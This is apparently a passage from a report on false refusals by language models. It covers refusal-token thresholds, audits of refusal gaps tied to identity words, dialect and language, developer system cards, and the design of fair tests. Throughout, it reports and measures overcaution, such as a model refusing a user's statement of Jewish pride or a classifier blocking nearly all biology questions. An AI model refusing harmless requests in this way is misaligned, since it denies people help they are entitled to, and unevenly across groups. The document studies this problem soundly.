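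Instructions can also shift a model's refusal threshold in an unintended direction. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models, of the kind a court could run on its own computers, refused more harmless requests when told they were working in a legal setting. A lawyer who explains the professional reason for a question may therefore get less help than someone who gives no reason.

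### Refusal tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) used these probabilities to give a model a visible refusal score. They put one special token at the start of every refusal in the training data and another at the start of every answer, so the trained model begins each reply with one of the two. The operator chooses a threshold *T*, and the model refuses when the probability of the refusal token exceeds *T*.

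They tested this on Llama 3 8B with 1,000 requests that the model should decline and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Many of the requests to decline were not dangerous, such as questions with missing information or about the model's own feelings. With ordinary sampling, the model wrongly declined 13.3% of the requests it should answer. Setting *T* to 0.1 raised this to 22.8%, but it also raised correct refusals in every category, for example from 90.7% to 95.0% for incomplete questions.

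A version with a separate refusal token for each of five kinds of request did better. Jain and colleagues set *T* to 0.1 for only two of the kinds. Correct refusals rose from 85.2% to 90.1% for questions that treat the model as a person, and from 85.6% to 93.6% for questions with no settled answer. False refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. Because the thresholds depend on the kind of request, the operator does not need to know anything about the user. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the test questions.

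The probability of a refusal token is poorly calibrated. The predicted refusal rate was on average 27 percentage points away from the actual rate, and a simple rescaling reduced the gap only to 23. The token also did not always match the reply that followed, since 46 of the 323 replies that began with the token for an answer were refusals.

For harmless requests, training examples mattered more than the threshold. The model wrongly declined 32.9% of them when its training data contained refusals but no answered requests that resembled the refused ones. Adding about 1,000 such examples lowered the rate to 13.3%. Jain and colleagues did not compare groups of users, but an auditor with access to this kind of refusal score could compare its distribution between groups, as NIST does with face scores.

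*ALTSTEER* (2026) uses a different explicit score, how far a model's internal activity on a request points in the direction associated with refusal, and sets the cut-off at zero. Lower cut-offs caught more of the requests that needed intervention but also picked out many that did not.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, so that the company can make the model's refusals more conservative for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Those users effectively face a separate threshold. If OpenAI wrongly flags members of one group more often, they will get more false refusals even if the model treats identical requests alike.

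### What a clean measurement needs

Measuring a false refusal rate requires a set of requests that everyone agrees are harmless. Neuwinger and colleagues made theirs by replacing the dangerous words in harmful prompts with innocent ones. They asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers of 11 languages to check a sample. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because a reworded prompt still seemed harmful. If that sample is typical, a model that declined only the disputed requests would have a measured false refusal rate of 35%.

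The share of requests that are harmful is also unknown. Suppose a model declines 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. In a test where half the requests are harmful, 99% of its refusals are correct. If one request in 1,000 is harmful in ordinary use, only about 9% of its refusals are correct. The false refusal rate is 1% in both cases, but a developer deciding how cautious to make the model needs to know how many people with harmless requests it will turn away for each misuse it prevents.

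Most tests record which group a request mentions, but not which group the person asking belongs to. A Jewish student and an antisemite may both ask about Judaism, so counting refusals of questions about Judaism does not measure how often the model refuses Jewish users.

### False refusals set off by identity words

The largest of the recent audits, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), covers both kinds of error. The audit collected 7.1 million replies to four sets of English prompts from 21 models whose weights anyone can download. Two of those models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, also classed each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful one. The table shows results on OR-Bench, which has about 80,000 harmless prompts that look risky and 655 harmful ones.

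| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

If the models were equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and differed only in their readiness to refuse, those with more false refusals would give fewer harmful answers. Across the 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), but with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4. In the table, Airavata still did worse than Qwen on both measures, so a high false refusal rate does not guarantee safety. This is consistent with the steering experiments, which changed one model at a time.

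The audit also used ToxiGen, a set of about 251,000 machine-written statements about 13 groups, roughly half of them hostile. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless statements overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people. In one example, Llama-3-8B refused to answer a message expressing pride in being Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

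Comparing raw refusal rates between groups is misleading if more of the statements about one group are hostile. Suppose a model refuses 80% of hostile statements and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they concern. If 60% of the statements about one group are hostile and 40% of those about another, the model will refuse 52% of statements about the first group and 38% about the second. Al Hasan and Biswas adjusted for this difference and found that it changed Llama-3-8B's refusal rates by about one percentage point at most.

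They also conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Their figures support this only weakly. The main evidence comes from Airavata, a small Indian model that gave harmful answers to 9.0% of hostile prompts about mental disability, compared with 2.6% to 5.7% for other groups. In most of the other models, the rate was below 1% for every group, and mental disability did not consistently have the highest rate; for DeepSeek-R1-7B it had the lowest.

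The choice of judge matters much more for harmful answers than for refusals. The two judges' estimates of the models' false refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.36 for harmful answers. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers to hostile statements at 0.11%, and the other at 1.12%. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point between groups' harmful answer rates therefore means little. The findings on false refusals are better established, but all of the models are now old, and most are small.

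Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite about 47,000 hateful or offensive English posts in polite language, a task meant to reduce abuse. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the set of posts. These figures include replies in which the model did the task but added moral advice.

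The share of posts about nationality was 1.63 times as high among refused posts as among all posts. The ratio was 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology, and 0.81 for gender and sex. If a model refused 10% of all posts, a ratio of 1.63 would mean that it refused about 16% of posts about nationality. The refused posts were also more toxic on average, and Im and colleagues analysed toxicity and target group separately, so some of the difference between groups may come from how hateful the posts were.

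### Hostile requests and the group they target

A model can also refuse to write abuse about some groups more often than about others. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 templates for requests such as an essay arguing that a group should not hold important jobs. They made 41 versions of each template, differing only in the group targeted, for a total of 32,800 requests. They gave these to GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

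Every request was harmful, so a refusal was correct and compliance was a false negative. Among religions, the models refused most often when the target was Jewish or Muslim people and least often when it was Taoists. Among nationalities, requests about Mexicans were always among the three most refused, and those about Americans, Canadians and French people among the least refused. The models generally refused more often when the target was transgender people than when it was other men and women, except for GPT-4o, which showed no statistically significant difference by gender. When a target combined an identity with a high refusal rate and one with a low rate, the combined rate was usually closer to the high one.

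Using identical templates makes these comparisons stronger than those based on separate sets of prompts. The reply categories are less reliable. Each model helped classify its own replies, and the classifications agreed well with human reviewers on which replies were outright refusals, but poorly on whether the rest complied fully or complied with a disclaimer.

Together with the false refusals in the 2026 audit, these results look like the upward shift in scores from group A to group B, because text about Jewish people drew more correct refusals in one study and more false refusals in the other. However, the studies used different models. In the 2026 audit, Llama-3.1-8B also gave slightly more harmful answers to hostile prompts about Jewish people than to the average hostile prompt, which a simple shift would not produce. That result rests on roughly 19 replies and on a judgement that the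 two judges often disagreed about.

### Stated identity and dialect

*Dialect vs Demographics* tests how a user's stated identity and dialect affect a model's responses. Haq and Saldías used 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia articles on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked two small models to respond to each in one sentence. In some versions the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean male sales executive. In others the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard English.

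Only Google's Gemma-3-12B refused any requests, and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B answered all of them. After adjustment for the difficulty of each prompt, Gemma's refusal rate was 7.5 percentage points higher when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be white, and 1.8 points lower when the user claimed to be Singaporean. When the only sign of identity was dialect, the estimated chance of a refusal fell to nearly zero.

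Gemma gave about 2,200 replies under each condition. About 29% were evasions when the user claimed to be Black, compared with 5% for African American English, 4% for standard English without a biography and 0.7% for Singapore English. Most of the fall in refusals therefore came from leaving out the biography, and only Singapore English had a rate clearly below that of standard English.

Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were explicit and based on policy. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt, and may reflect confusion about an unfinished sentence. Such confusion would not excuse a difference between Black and white users, because their requests were identical apart from one word. But the prompts described each identity in only one way, so another phrasing might produce a different gap.

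Prompts in dialect also received slightly less protection. A classifier rated how negatively each reply portrayed its subject compared with the original Wikipedia text. On a scale from 0 to 1, replies to Singapore English were 0.016 more negative than replies to standard English, and replies to African American English were 0.006 more negative. Haq and Saldías interpret this as a sign that the model's caution depends on explicit identity words. They tested only harmless prompts, and they wrote the dialect instructions themselves with help from a language model, so their results don't establish how much protection real speakers lose when a request is harmful.

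Real users seldom state their race, but chatbots that remember earlier conversations may remember a stated identity in every later one. Earlier work cited by Haq and Saldías found similar effects in larger models. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all now out of date, withheld information more often from users who described themselves as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States.

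### Refusals across languages

The most recent comparison is from Neuwinger and colleagues (October 2026). They rebuilt 200 harmful English requests in 60 languages and wrote harmless counterparts. They also used a different source to make a second set of harmless requests in 44 languages. The table gives averages for five of the models.

| Model | Harmful, original English: answered | Harmful, translated: answered | Harmless, first set: refused | Harmless, second set: refused |
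|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 17.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% | 45.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 7.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% | 12.8% |

Olmo answered about one in seven of the translated harmful requests, but it would have appeared perfectly safe in a test in English alone. Llama did better in translation than in English, so the direction of the gap depends on the model. The table averages over all the languages, so it does not show how much false refusals vary between them.

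Im and colleagues found that refusal rates differed widely between languages. Gemma 2 9B refused to rewrite more than 40% of the Spanish posts, while GPT-4o mini refused 0.44% of the Chinese ones. The posts came from different collections, so language may not be the cause. In a better test, the researchers translated English posts into Chinese for rewriting, then translated the results back into English. GPT-4o mini's refusals fell from 11.8% to 1.1% on the same posts. Im and colleagues suspect that low refusal rates in Chinese reflect a weaker ability to recognise hateful text, which would mean less protection against real abuse.

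Measuring refusals in languages other than English is difficult. The standard detector for OR-Bench searches for English phrases, so *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* had to compile lists of French and German refusal phrases from the models' own replies.

Recent commercial models rarely refuse medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) asked four models 400 such questions in each of nine languages and counted a reply as a refusal only if it gave no substantive answer. GPT-4o refused 16 of 3,600 questions (0.44%). Fourteen of those 16 were in Zulu and Swahili, where the refusal rates were 2.0% and 1.5%. The newer GPT-5.4 refused about two questions, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

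### What developers report

Developers' own reports also suggest that false refusals are becoming rare. In the system card released with Claude Opus 5, Anthropic places the model's false refusal rate among the lowest of any recent model. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports very low rates on requests related to usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Both statements cover all the tested requests together, and neither gives a rate for any language or group of users.

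Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. A simple shift towards refusal would produce the same pattern. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the disallowed requests in its cybersecurity tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To tell whether this increase reflects better judgement or greater caution, a security engineer would also need to know how often Astra refuses legitimate work.

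A model's refusal rate can also differ from how often its users are blocked. Fable 5 rarely refused harmless requests in Anthropic's own tests, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes an outside test in which the model's separate classifier blocked nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

Newer models have made the problem small for large groups. Each language supplied a ninth of the questions in *HealMed*, so two refusals in 3,600 cannot amount to more than 0.5% of any language's questions. But a low overall rate does not rule out a high rate for a very small group, as the example of the toxicologists showed. The older audits cannot settle what happens to such groups today, because they tested models that few people still use. They show that identity words and language have caused uneven refusals before, which is a good reason to keep checking.

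A developer's refusal test that finds no problems is also weak reassurance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

### What a proper test would report

A proper test would measure the whole product as people use it, including the developer's instructions and guard model. For each group, it would report the share of harmless requests declined and the share of harmful ones answered, since improving one figure can worsen the other. It would also identify which component declined each request, so the developer would know what to fix.

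A request can be linked to a group by what it mentions, by what the system knows about the user, or by its language or dialect. A tester should vary one of these at a time and keep the rest of the request identical, as Khorramrouz and Levy did with their templates. Native speakers should write the versions in each language and dialect.

Several people, including members of the groups concerned, should label the requests before any model receives them. The tester can then report one false refusal rate for requests that everyone considered harmless and another for disputed ones. The tester should also count outright refusals, requests for clarification and answers with added moral advice separately, because they burden the user to different degrees. Each request should be sent to the model several times, and people should check a sample of the automatic judgements in every language.

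The test also needs to be large. A tester needs about 2,300 harmless requests from each group to reliably detect a difference between false refusal rates of 1% and 2%, and about 23,500 if the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%. Using identical requests for each group reduces these numbers somewhat, but XSTest, one of the sets in the 2026 audit, has only 250 harmless prompts in total. A model that refused none of them could still have a true rate of 1.2%.

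Outside researchers can build such a test, but only the developer can see how often each kind of request occurs in real use. A developer could draw a random sample of refused conversations, have reviewers decide which were harmless, and publish the results by language and subject, with the number of conversations behind each rate. Race and religion would be harder to cover, because most users never state them and the developer should not guess. For those groups, tests with matched requests are the best available evidence.
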